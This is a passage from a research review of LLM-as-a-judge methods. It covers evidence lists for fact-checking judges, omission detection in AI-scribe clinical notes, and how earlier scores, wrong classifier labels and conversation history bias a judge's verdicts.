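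The cause of the loss is also uncertain, because the lock adds a second call and freezes the record as well as removing the source. Singh did not test two calls with the source still visible in the second, a design that *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) uses for fact-checking. If a judge in that condition matched the structured prompt, the missing source would be the likely cause of the loss. If it did as badly as the lock, the likely cause would be the extra call or the frozen record.

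The judges may have been more cautious under the lock, so some of the lost agreement may come from ties rather than wrong choices. Every human label names a winner, so a tie always counts as a disagreement. Singh doesn't report how often the judges called ties, but Tapwal and colleagues saw ties rise sharply when they told judges to score only from their notes.

### Keeping the record and the source

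Singh recommends keeping the record for audit, but also showing the final judge the source and allowing corrections when the record is incomplete. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSCORE*, had already built a similar grader for students' answers. One call extracts the parts of an answer that the marking scheme mentions, and a second call is given both the extract and the original answer and assigns the mark.

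The first call made enough mistakes to justify letting the final call see the original answer. Its count of the student's suggestions for improving an experiment's design matched the human annotators' count in only 72% of 258 science answers. A final call locked to the evidence record would have inherited the wrong count in the rest. The two-call grader usually came closer to human marks than a single call did, but Llama-3.1-70B matched the human mark on 82% of biology answers with one call and 74% with two. Wang, Ding and colleagues didn't test a locked version, so their results can't show how much the second look at the answer helped.

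Letting the final judge see the source also has drawbacks. Any misleading note in the source can again affect the verdict directly, and the verdict may rest on something the record never mentions. When the judge sees only the record, an auditor who reads the record has read all the evidence the judge received, but still needs the source to find out what the record left out.

The source can also mislead a judge that has already found the right evidence. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts from judges that had explained the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly identified what was wrong with the worse answer, but the judge still chose that answer. A final judge given only the explanation might not have been swayed by the answer's superficial appeal. Singh didn't specifically select pairs in which the worse answer had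 this appeal, so judging from the record alone could work better on such pairs than his averages suggest.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, offer a compromise for tasks with a marking scheme. Their system, RULERS, turns the scheme into a fixed checklist. A model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which software checks against the text where it can. A formula, calibrated to human standards using 200 examples that people have scored, then converts the marks into a score. This final step uses only the record but requires no new judgement, because the model has already judged each item with access to the text.

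On a set of student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, rose from 0.44 when it scored directly to 0.71 with RULERS. The rival methods in the main comparison had no access to the 200 scored examples that RULERS used, though Hong and colleagues report that calibration alone doesn't explain the gains. When Llama-3.1-8B judged summaries, RULERS scored 0.21, below the 0.26 of a simpler checklist method. A strength or flaw that no checklist item covers also can't affect the marks, even though the model can detect it in the text.

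## Listing the evidence on both sides before a fact-check

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu tested a two-step method for judges that check facts. One call lists the evidence for and against a claim, and a second call receives both the list and the original evidence before giving the verdict. The list made one common error less frequent for three of four judges, but most of the errors remained, often after the judge had written down the evidence against its own verdict.

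### A claim with evidence on both sides

Each judge reads a claim with some evidence and answers "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". Xu studied cases where the benchmark's label is "conflicting" but the judge answers "supports" or "refutes".

One such claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, but also indicates that prolonged use of an N-95 mask could raise carbon dioxide in patients with lung disease. The benchmark labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three older models answered "refutes", with an average stated confidence of 0.96. It is debatable whether the panel was wrong, since a rise in carbon dioxide is not a lack of oxygen, and many readers would also call the claim false.

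The claims come from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of real claims that journalists had investigated. Its "conflicting" label covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Xu took 285 claims, of which 150 were labelled "conflicting", 100 were labelled "supported" or "refuted", and 35 lacked enough evidence. The judges received the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected, so a poor search can't explain a one-sided verdict.

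Xu tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, with reasoning off or minimal. In a single call, the models ruled for or against 21% to 48% of the claims with conflicting evidence. They also did this for 9% to 29% of the claims that lacked evidence, so the problem is not specific to conflict.

### Two calls with the source still visible

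In the two-stage version, the first call lists the items that support or refute the claim, keeping the two groups separate. Its prompt doesn't mention verdicts. The second call starts afresh with the claim, the same evidence and the list, and follows the same instructions as the single-call judge. The single-call judge already writes one to three sentences of reasoning before its verdict, so the experiment compares a short explanation with a full list.

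The table shows two kinds of error. A wrong direction is a verdict of "supports" or "refutes" on a conflicting claim. A false conflict is a verdict of "conflicting" on a claim that the benchmark labels "supported" or "refuted".

| Judge | Wrong direction: one call | Wrong direction: with list | False conflict: one call | False conflict: with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
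| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% |

The first three judges chose a wrong direction significantly less often with the list, though the result for gpt-oss-120b was barely significant (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 18.1 percentage points). Mistral Small 4 did not improve. GPT-5.6 Terra improved but also reported more than twice as many false conflicts, an increase of 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). A form with a space for each side may encourage a judge to find evidence for both.

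That trade-off looks acceptable in Xu's sample because more than half of the claims are conflicting. In the test portion of the full dataset, only 6.3% are conflicting, while 87.5% are supported or refuted. If the rates in the table held for 1,000 claims in those proportions, the list would prevent about 7 wrong directions for GPT-5.6 Terra but add about 96 false conflicts. It would be worthwhile only if a developer considered a wrong direction almost 14 times as bad as a false conflict. For gpt-oss-120b, the list would prevent about 6 wrong directions without a similar increase in false conflicts.

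The net figures also don't show that models made new errors while correcting old ones. With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 24 of its 44 wrong directions but ended up with 27, so at least 7 were new. Mistral Small 4 corrected 14 of 32 and ended up with 37. Some of these changes may be random, since Xu ran each condition only once. When a different hosting provider served gpt-oss-120b with the same single-call prompt, 22% of its verdicts changed. Its wrong directions fell from 48.3% to 38.8%, about as much as they fell with the list.

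Singh's experiment left open whether the evidence lock did harm by adding a call or by hiding the source. Xu's experiment helps answer this because it added a call and kept the source. Counting both kinds of error, GPT-5.6 Terra made 6 fewer errors with the list, Claude Sonnet 5 made 9 fewer, gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer, and Mistral Small 4 made the same number. A second call therefore needn't make verdicts worse. But the tasks differ and Xu tested no locked version, so this is only weak evidence that the missing source caused the harm in Singh's experiment.

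### Opposing evidence on the judge's own list

Xu then checked the lists behind the remaining wrong directions. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence against its verdict in 18 of 27 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33, typically with two opposing items.

The list helps show where a judge went wrong. If it contains evidence on both sides and the judge still picks one, the error arose between observation and verdict, and a more thorough list is unlikely to fix it. If it contains only one side, the observations were already incomplete. One-sided lists accounted for about a third of the remaining errors for the two proprietary judges, 31 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b, and 24 of 37 for Mistral Small 4, which may be why Mistral gained nothing from listing the evidence.

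However, a judge that lists an opposing item doesn't have to give the verdict "conflicting". A careful fact-checker might write down a weak objection and then rightly dismiss it. To show that these overrides are a fault, we would need to know how often the lists also contained opposing items when the judge correctly chose a direction. Xu doesn't report that figure for the lists, but a separate test includes the comparison.

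### Asking only whether the evidence is mixed

In this test, a fresh call gives the judge the claim and the evidence, but not its earlier verdict or the four possible answers. The judge must report whether the evidence contains both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each side. A side without a quotation counts as absent.

A judge that said yes to everything would appear to recognise every conflict, and one that rarely said yes would appear to miss them. Before running the test, Xu therefore set three conditions for trusting a judge's answers:

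- The judge says yes on at least 70% of the conflicting claims that it had itself labelled "conflicting".
- It says yes on fewer than 50% of the claims on which it had correctly chosen a direction.
- It says yes more often on its wrong directions than on its correct ones, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met all three. The other two, gpt-oss-120b (56%) and Mistral Small 4 (54%), failed the first, so the test can't show whether they recognise conflicts that they then ignore.

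When asked whether the evidence was mixed, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly picked a direction, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. On claims where they had picked the right direction, and the benchmark had no conflict, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time. Both judges could therefore usually detect a conflict when asked about it.

Xu notes that these shares (66% and 62%) are close to the shares of errors in which the lists contained opposing evidence (67% and 70%), and treats this as strong support for the test. But the percentages describe different sets of errors, so they could match even if the two methods disagreed about particular claims. Comparing the methods claim by claim is a better check. The lists and the separate question agreed on 80% of all conflicting claims for GPT-5.6 Terra and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.

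The test shows that a judge can recognise a conflict when a question directs its attention there, but not that it had recognised the conflict while reaching its verdict. Xu tried to find out from the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned to each possible verdict. At the verdict field, the model gave the word it chose a probability of at least 0.99998, and on all 57 of its wrong directions "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely continuations. The model had already settled on a verdict in the preceding sentence or two of reasoning, so the final probabilities couldn't show whether it had ever considered "conflicting".

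None of these prompts contained a reviewer's opinion or an earlier score, so the errors can't have come from deferring to one. A judge can fail to act on its own observations without any outside pressure.

### Findings that do not reach the verdict

Other evaluators have shown the same gap, sometimes contradicting their own reasoning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge checking a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence saying that the holiday honours them, marked it as refuting the claim, and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict.

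When ten judges each checked the same 293 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues found 27 cases in which the verdict contradicted every passage the judge had assessed with confidence. Eight of the ten judges did this at least once, and in 19 of the 27 cases the passages pointed to the correct label. These contradictions occurred in about 1% of judgements, so they are much rarer than the errors Xu studied. They are also easier to repair, because software can compare the verdict with the passage assessments without deciding how much each piece of evidence matters.

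Graders can find a fault and then fail to deduct enough for it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an LLM auditor reviewed research packages with planted flaws. It correctly marked one type of flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but the score didn't fall as far as the marking scheme required. In two of the worked examples in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge identifies the key error in a student's mathematics but still gives a higher mark than the expert did.

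*The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests that models should produce findings and a fixed rule should turn them into a verdict. This would stop a judge from ignoring its own record. However, in *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu had a model divide each claim into parts and say whether the evidence on each part was supporting, refuting or mixed, then used a rule to work out the verdict. On claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", accuracy was 39%, compared with 78% for the panel of three older models, because the rule couldn't tell an important part from a trivial one.

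Using the same findings only to block the panel's verdicts did less damage, though accuracy on those claims still fell to 65%. For example, the panel correctly answered "supports" for a claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, which the evidence overwhelmingly supported, but a mixed finding on a peripheral point changed the verdict to "conflicting". A fixed rule is safer when the marking scheme already specifies how each finding should affect the score, as it did for the critical flaws in the research packages.

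Voting can also discard a sound observation. The panel of three older models wrongly picked a direction on 28 conflicting claims. Xu had complete votes for 27 of them, and in 13 of those, two models outvoted one that had declined to pick a direction. One of these was the claim that waving the British flag will result in arrest. One model noted that flag displays in Northern Ireland can raise public-order concerns and answered "conflicting", but the other two relied on the general rule that waving the flag is legal.

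### Wording mattered more than listing

The instructions in these experiments already favoured "conflicting". They described four situations that call for it, told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three examples, all with "conflicting" as the answer. Xu also ran the single-call judges with a neutral prompt that gave only the four labels and a few words about each. All four judges then picked a wrong direction on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims. The full instructions lowered that rate by 15 to 38 percentage points, whereas the list lowered it by 8 to 11 points for the three judges it helped.

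An intermediate prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the warning about mixed cases, but dropped the four situations and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra did exactly as well with this version as with the full one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did about the same. The open-weight judges did worse, gpt-oss-120b by 13 points and Mistral Small 4 by 25. A developer using one of the stronger judges might get most of the benefit from a clear definition and a single warning.

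Part of the reason may be that the benchmark's "conflicting" label also covers claims that are true but misleading, which a judge can't infer from the word alone. The longer prompts may have helped by explaining what the annotators meant, rather than by making the judge act on evidence it would otherwise ignore. The comparison with listing is also uneven, because Xu tested the list only with the full instructions, whose wording had already removed many of the errors. The list might have had a larger effect with the neutral prompt.

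Xu says in one place that the full instructions produced fewer false conflicts than the neutral prompt, and in another that they produced more. The signs in the results table fit the second statement. If that statement is correct, the full instructions added between 2 and 15 false conflicts per 100 one-sided claims.

### Two reviewers and twenty claims

All these error rates depend on the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, which nobody has independently confirmed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators repeat the work on 100 claims and report a kappa of 0.619 across all four labels, which is substantial agreement. But only 6% to 8% of the dataset's claims are labelled conflicting, so 100 typical claims would include just a handful, and the overall kappa is weak evidence of how reliable that label is.

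Xu planned an independent check but abandoned it after a trial round. Two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims using shared written rules with five options, and agreed on 10. The result was worse for the distinction that matters most here, whether a claim should keep its "conflicting" verdict. One reviewer kept that verdict for three claims and the other for two, with no claim in common. They agreed on the other 15 only in that neither chose "conflicting". Kappa for this distinction was -0.136, which means they agreed slightly less than chance would produce. After discussing the five disputed claims, they kept one as conflicting.

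Some of the claims may have no right answer. In a separate reading of the same 20, Xu judged nine too vague to be true or false. Four of the nine gave no date or period, and another four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying them.

The finding about recognition depends much less on the labels than the apparent benefit of listing does. If GPT-5.6 Terra quotes material evidence on both sides in one call and answers "refutes" in another, the two answers are hard to reconcile under its instructions, whichever label is right. But giving more claims the verdict "conflicting" is an improvement only if those claims really are conflicting.

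## Listing the facts before reading the work to be graded

A judge that takes notes while reading can easily miss what the work leaves out. Suppose the agent in the database case was also supposed to back up the old database but didn't. If there is nothing about a backup in its log, the judge may not think of one either. Before opening the log, the judge could guard against this by listing what a finished migration must include, much as an examiner using sequential unmasking describes the trace before seeing the suspect's print. The verdict then depends on how good that list is.

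### When the judge writes its own answer key

Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench, had the judge solve a mathematics problem and then grade other models' answers using its own solution as a reference. The risk is that the solution is wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

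Experts and language models then judged the same 1,200 answers to these questions and to 160 harder ones about business and finance. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own solution as the reference, its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. A self-written reference therefore fails on the questions where a correct one would help most. Judges were also more likely to mark a wrong answer correct if they had written it themselves, perhaps because the same mistake affected both the answer and the judgement.

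A wrong reference is worse than no reference. On questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a reference written by a person, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with one edited to be wrong. A reference from an unrelated question didn't lower agreement overall (0.50), so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement was 0.61 when the reference was GPT-4o's own solution and people had confirmed it was correct, so a developer may only need someone to check the judge's solutions rather than write new ones.

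A correct reference can also stop style from influencing the verdict. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text. One of them, Kev-4B, was 26 percentage points less accurate at comparing two answers when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one. Scoring each answer separately cut the gap to about 12 points. The gap disappeared when GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer and Kev-4B only had to judge whether each answer's conclusion agreed with it. Length and formatting have little bearing on such a narrow question.

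The narrow question works badly when many different answers would be acceptable. On tasks with precise instructions, such as a required format, Kev-4B picked the best of four answers only 28% of the time with a reference, barely better than guessing, and 50% of the time with a checklist. Another model had written part of each task's checklist before being given any answers. Subramanian found that these checklists improved the weaker judges but made almost no difference to the five strongest.

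### Clinical notes with one fact missing

The most detailed test of listing facts first concerns medical notes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and in three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of their errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can detect these omissions by comparing the note with a transcript. The researchers have a commercial interest in the result, because they did the study at Composo, where they build evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements made on it.

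Fox and colleagues first looked for an answer key in the notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of practice consultations, but each of the 98 notes they audited differed materially from the transcript of its consultation. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, used the list to repair the clinician's note, and made a second version of the note with a single error.

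The result is 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a flawed version of it. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact, such as the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In the other 202, it contains an added or altered fact. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note. Of the attempts at complete removal, 44% failed the researchers' checks, often because some trace of the fact remained.

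If the note wrongly says that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the judge can check that sentence against the transcript. If the note omits the clindamycin allergy, it contains no false sentence to check, so the judge must notice the allergy in the transcript and think to look for it in the note. It must do the same for every other important fact. *AbsenceBench*, an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, found that language models also struggle to notice omissions outside medicine. Models did much better when a marker showed where text was missing, but a judge can't add such markers without already knowing what the note omits.

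Fox and colleagues ran eight versions of an ordinary judge on 495 of the pairs. Each version checked either accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and answered either once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below the other note in the pair, with ties counting as half, so that 0.5 is chance. Results for the eight versions ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

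In practice, a judge sees one note and has no perfect version of it for comparison. In that setting, the best of the judge versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

All eight judges used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Two were also tested with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they were still far better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions. But one of these two flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and under 4% of the clean ones, so the poor results on single notes don't apply to every model.

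### Remedies that made the judge stricter

Most attempts to fix the prompt changed how often the judge flagged problems, without making it much better at telling flawed notes from clean ones. Asking the yes-or-no judges to check completeness raised the share of omissions they flagged from about 10% to just over 40%, but they then also flagged 32% of clean notes. Combining eight answers instead of using one raised discrimination by only 0.036 on average.

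Rewording the prompt for the company's own judge helped slightly. The prompt included a line saying that omissions were not errors, and deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms, but the false alarm rate was already 12%, and discrimination reached only 0.556.

The researchers also used GEPA, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading about its failures. For the best ordinary judge, the selected prompt improved discrimination by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but by only 0.4 points on 47 others, far less than the variation between runs. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. With reasoning off and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the judge had little room to do this, and the prompt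 initially looked like another failure.

### Checking the note fact by fact

The pipeline replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a closed question about each fact. It gives each stage only part of the material.

| Stage | What the model sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The transcript | About 39 facts, with evidence for each |
| Audit | The transcript and the list | About 38 facts, graded critical, supporting or peripheral |
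| Check | The note and the facts, without their grades | "Full", "partial" or "absent" for each fact |
| Second look | The note and the facts marked absent | Corrections, each with a quotation from the note |

The note can't influence the list, because neither of the first two stages is given the note. Software compares their prompts with passages from the note and stops the run if it finds a match. The checker isn't given the transcript, so a fact that the first stage misses can't be added later, as under an evidence lock. That may matter little here, since a similar extraction step, used to build the benchmark, recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for the same kind of consultation.

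Fox and colleagues withhold the severity grades because a checker that is told a fact is critical may search harder for it. This could bias the verdict, since a fact's importance has no bearing on whether the note contains it. The precaution is sensible, but they did not measure whether showing the grades would change the verdicts.

The second look is meant to catch facts that the checker overlooked. The model must quote the words in the note that state the fact, and software accepts the correction only if those words appear in the note. In the main test, the second look reversed 79 of 299 "absent" verdicts, but this made no measurable difference to how well the pipeline separated flawed notes from clean ones. It also accounted for about a third of the cost of the stages that run on each note.

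In the last step, a fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent. Averaging the verdicts works much less well because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On 47 consultations not used in the prompt searches, the rule caught 20.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms, while an average of the same verdicts caught 7.6% at that false-alarm rate. Xu's fixed rule for fact-checking failed because it treated trivial and important findings alike. The audit stage avoids this by grading each fact's importance before any model reads the note.

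That makes the grades important, and they may be too severe. A physician co-author regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and called only one critical at first, then six after an unblinded review. All ten still seemed clinically relevant.

### The same procedure in one call

The researchers later tried the discarded prompt again, this time letting the judge reason, with a limit of 12,000 tokens. The prompt tells the judge to mentally list the important facts and then check the note for them. In the table, the pipeline flags a note when a critical fact is missing, and the single call flags a note it scores below 10 out of 10.

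| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Discrimination on omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Discrimination on added or altered facts | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost of one run per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single call catches more omissions than the pipeline but raises more than twice as many false alarms. With a stricter threshold, its detection falls to 14.3% with 0.9% false alarms, so adjusting the threshold doesn't produce a compromise. The single call also looks cheaper than it is, because its detection figures come from a majority of three runs, which would cost about $0.14 per note. The pipeline costs the same if a developer checks about four notes per consultation and reuses the list of facts.

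A flag from the pipeline includes the missing fact, so a doctor can check it quickly. Fox and colleagues describe the single call's flag as only a score, although the prompt also has an instruction to list what is missing. They didn't report how accurate that list was.

The pipeline is much worse at detecting added or altered facts. A list of what a note must contain can't reveal a false statement added to the note. A developer who used the pipeline would need a second judge to check accuracy.

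The single call has the note in its prompt from the start, and it still caught more omissions than the pipeline, so hiding the note while listing the facts isn't necessary for finding omissions. Hiding it might still produce a better list, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

Hiding the work could matter more if the work contained something misleading, such as an agent's claim that every check had passed, but the experiment can't test that either. None of the prompts included an earlier score or a reviewer's opinion, so the results are about evidence that judges miss, not anchoring or sycophancy.

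Both thresholds also failed on notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of 87 notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of 174 notes in which a panel had confirmed no errors. The single call flagged 85% of the first group and 44% of the second. Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that did not count as errors under the panel's standard. The researchers then reset the single call's threshold on the real notes, but not the pipeline's, and the single call caught 32% of the omissions with 5% false alarms.

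### The list and the separate verdicts

The pipeline's advantage comes partly from having a list of facts and partly from giving a verdict on each one. To separate these effects, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score. On the 47 held-out consultations, the list raised the judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline, with no audit or second look, gave a verdict on each fact and reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is approximate because the judge with the list ran only once, and the ordinary judge's score varied from 0.508 to 0.603 between runs.

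Extra reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference. It raised the ordinary judge's score to 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it, both still well below the score of the simpler pipeline, whose checker used no reasoning.

Breaking the judgement into general criteria didn't help much. G-Eval, which scores several broad qualities, reached only 0.568 on omissions in the full set. The judge seems to need concrete facts to look for, such as "allergic to clindamycin", and a place to record whether it found each one.

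A sceptic could object that the pipeline does well because the researchers built the benchmark in the same way, by listing facts from transcripts, and partly with the same models. The researchers answer that a cruder fact-by-fact method, with different prompts and a different model extracting the facts, scored 0.801 on the held-out consultations. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would regard every missing fact as a fault, since a good note can be brief. The physician author reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. The physician didn't know which judge had given which verdict, but an independent reviewer's judgment would have been stronger evidence.

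### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method could detect an omission when the note still stated the fact somewhere else. For example, a note might no longer record a finding under "Examination" but still mention it in the doctor's assessment. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes. The single call flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

These may not be failures. The single call's prompt includes an instruction not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once, and the simpler pipeline's checker is instructed to accept a fact in an unexpected section. A judge that followed those instructions should pass most of these notes. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a doctor who read only the relevant section would miss it. They suggest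 checking each section separately, so that a finding missing from the examination section would count as missing there even if the assessment mentioned it.

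## Earlier scores, conversation history and stakes in the judge's context

A judge can also go wrong because its prompt contains something it doesn't need. Four experiments from 2026 kept the work being judged the same and added an earlier score, a run of earlier verdicts, a sentence about the consequences of the verdict, or other people's opinions. Unlike a judge that can query a database, these judges could only read, so they couldn't check whether the added material deserved any weight. In each experiment, the condition without the added material shows how the same judge performs when that material is masked.

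### A low score on an earlier draft

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues studied a common loop in which a model writes a draft, a judge scores it from 0 to 5, and any draft below 4 goes back for revision. When the judge scores the next draft, the earlier score may still be in its prompt.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, divided equally between summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models then scored each text many times in three conditions:

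- The prompt contained nothing about earlier attempts.
- A note said that the text was a revision.
- The prompt gave the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

The random score was unrelated to the quality of the text, but the judge had no way to detect this. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
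|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | -0.71 | -22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.41 | -14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -0.27 | -4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.25 | -3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.23 | -8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | -0.07 | -5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight drops in score were statistically significant; the exception was Llama-3.1-8B's. Scores fell by about 0.3 on average for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

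Suppose a first draft scores 3.8, and the writer improves it enough that GPT-4.1 would score the new draft 4.2 without any other context. With the earlier score in the prompt, the average shift lowers this to 3.79. The draft fails again, and the revision seems to have achieved nothing. To pass, a revised draft needs to be good enough to score 4.41 without the earlier score. A draft that would score 4.8 still passes, so the shift harms drafts just above the threshold. One of the real texts, a summary about relativity, showed the same pattern, with GPT-4.1 scoring it 4.25 on average without the metadata and 3.82 with it.

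The design can't show how much of the shift comes from the number itself, because the third condition also adds an attempt number and changes the layout, and no condition used the same layout with an irrelevant number. Every earlier score was also a failing one, so the design can't separate anchoring from a tendency to judge work more harshly if it has failed before. If the judge is anchoring, a high earlier score should raise the verdict, but if it is only harsher on work that has failed before, a high score might have no effect.

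Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave different results. On one piece of creative writing, its score usually began with a 5 without the metadata and virtually always with a 4 with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the metadata matters more than the size of the earlier score. But scores with the metadata averaged 4.36, so they included decimals, and looking only at the first digit would miss any variation in them. On the relativity summary, each extra point on the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27, as would be expected with anchoring.

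### A wrong label from an earlier classifier

The same researchers also used data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. A small classifier had sorted 441 messages into three categories and got 222 of them wrong, according to human labels. GPT-4.1 then judged the same messages. It corrected 48 of the classifier's errors when it didn't see the classifier's label and 25 when it did.

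The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. Seeing these labels lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on those messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 verdicts that were correct without the label, 17 (10.2%) changed to match the wrong label.

Because every label shown was wrong, the experiment measures only the harm from showing labels. In real use, the classifier's label would have been correct for those 219 messages, and GPT-4.1 got 52 of them wrong by itself. If seeing the correct label had corrected more than 23 of those 52 errors, showing the classifier's labels would have raised overall accuracy. Showing them would also have made the second judgement less independent of the first.

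### Reasoning first, or a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. The first was an instruction to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. The second was a warning that earlier scores and attempt numbers must not influence its judgement. The table shows results for the relativity summary and the 219 messages.

| Prompt | Summary score: no metadata | Summary score: earlier score shown | Messages right: no label | Messages right: wrong label shown |
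|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Reasoning first | 4.46 | 3.83 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Having the judge reason before scoring gave no clear protection. On the summary, it widened the gap from 0.43 to 0.63 by raising the score without metadata and leaving the score with metadata almost unchanged. On the messages, the wrong label still led to a loss of 5.5 percentage points, which is not clearly different from the 7.8-point loss with the ordinary prompt.

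This directly tests whether writing evidence first protects a judge from a misleading score, but it covers only one model, one summary and one set of messages. The reasoning also seems to have been brief, since the answers about the summary grew by only about 50 tokens. The required format listed the score before the rationale, so GPT-4.1 may have written some of its analysis after scoring.

The warning helped with the messages but not with the summary. With the warning, the summary passed at 4.04, but the warning had raised both scores and the gap between them was still 0.46. A developer who looked only at the 4.04 might miss this and think the bias had gone. The warning did remove the effect of the earlier score's size, so an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score no more than a 3.9 did.

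### A run of earlier verdicts

Developers sometimes have a model judge many items in one conversation because it costs less than starting a new one for each. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the verdicts already in the conversation affect the next one. Twelve models judged 63 items, answering yes or no to whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

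A model's most common answer with a conversation history differed from its most common answer without one in 15.3% of comparisons. The figure was 6% for meals and 29% for code. Fifty earlier verdicts had about the same effect as five, and the effect was more than twice as large on the items where a model's answers already varied most. In two models tested on code, the shift was much smaller when factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, replaced the earlier verdicts, so the verdicts mattered more than the length of the conversation.

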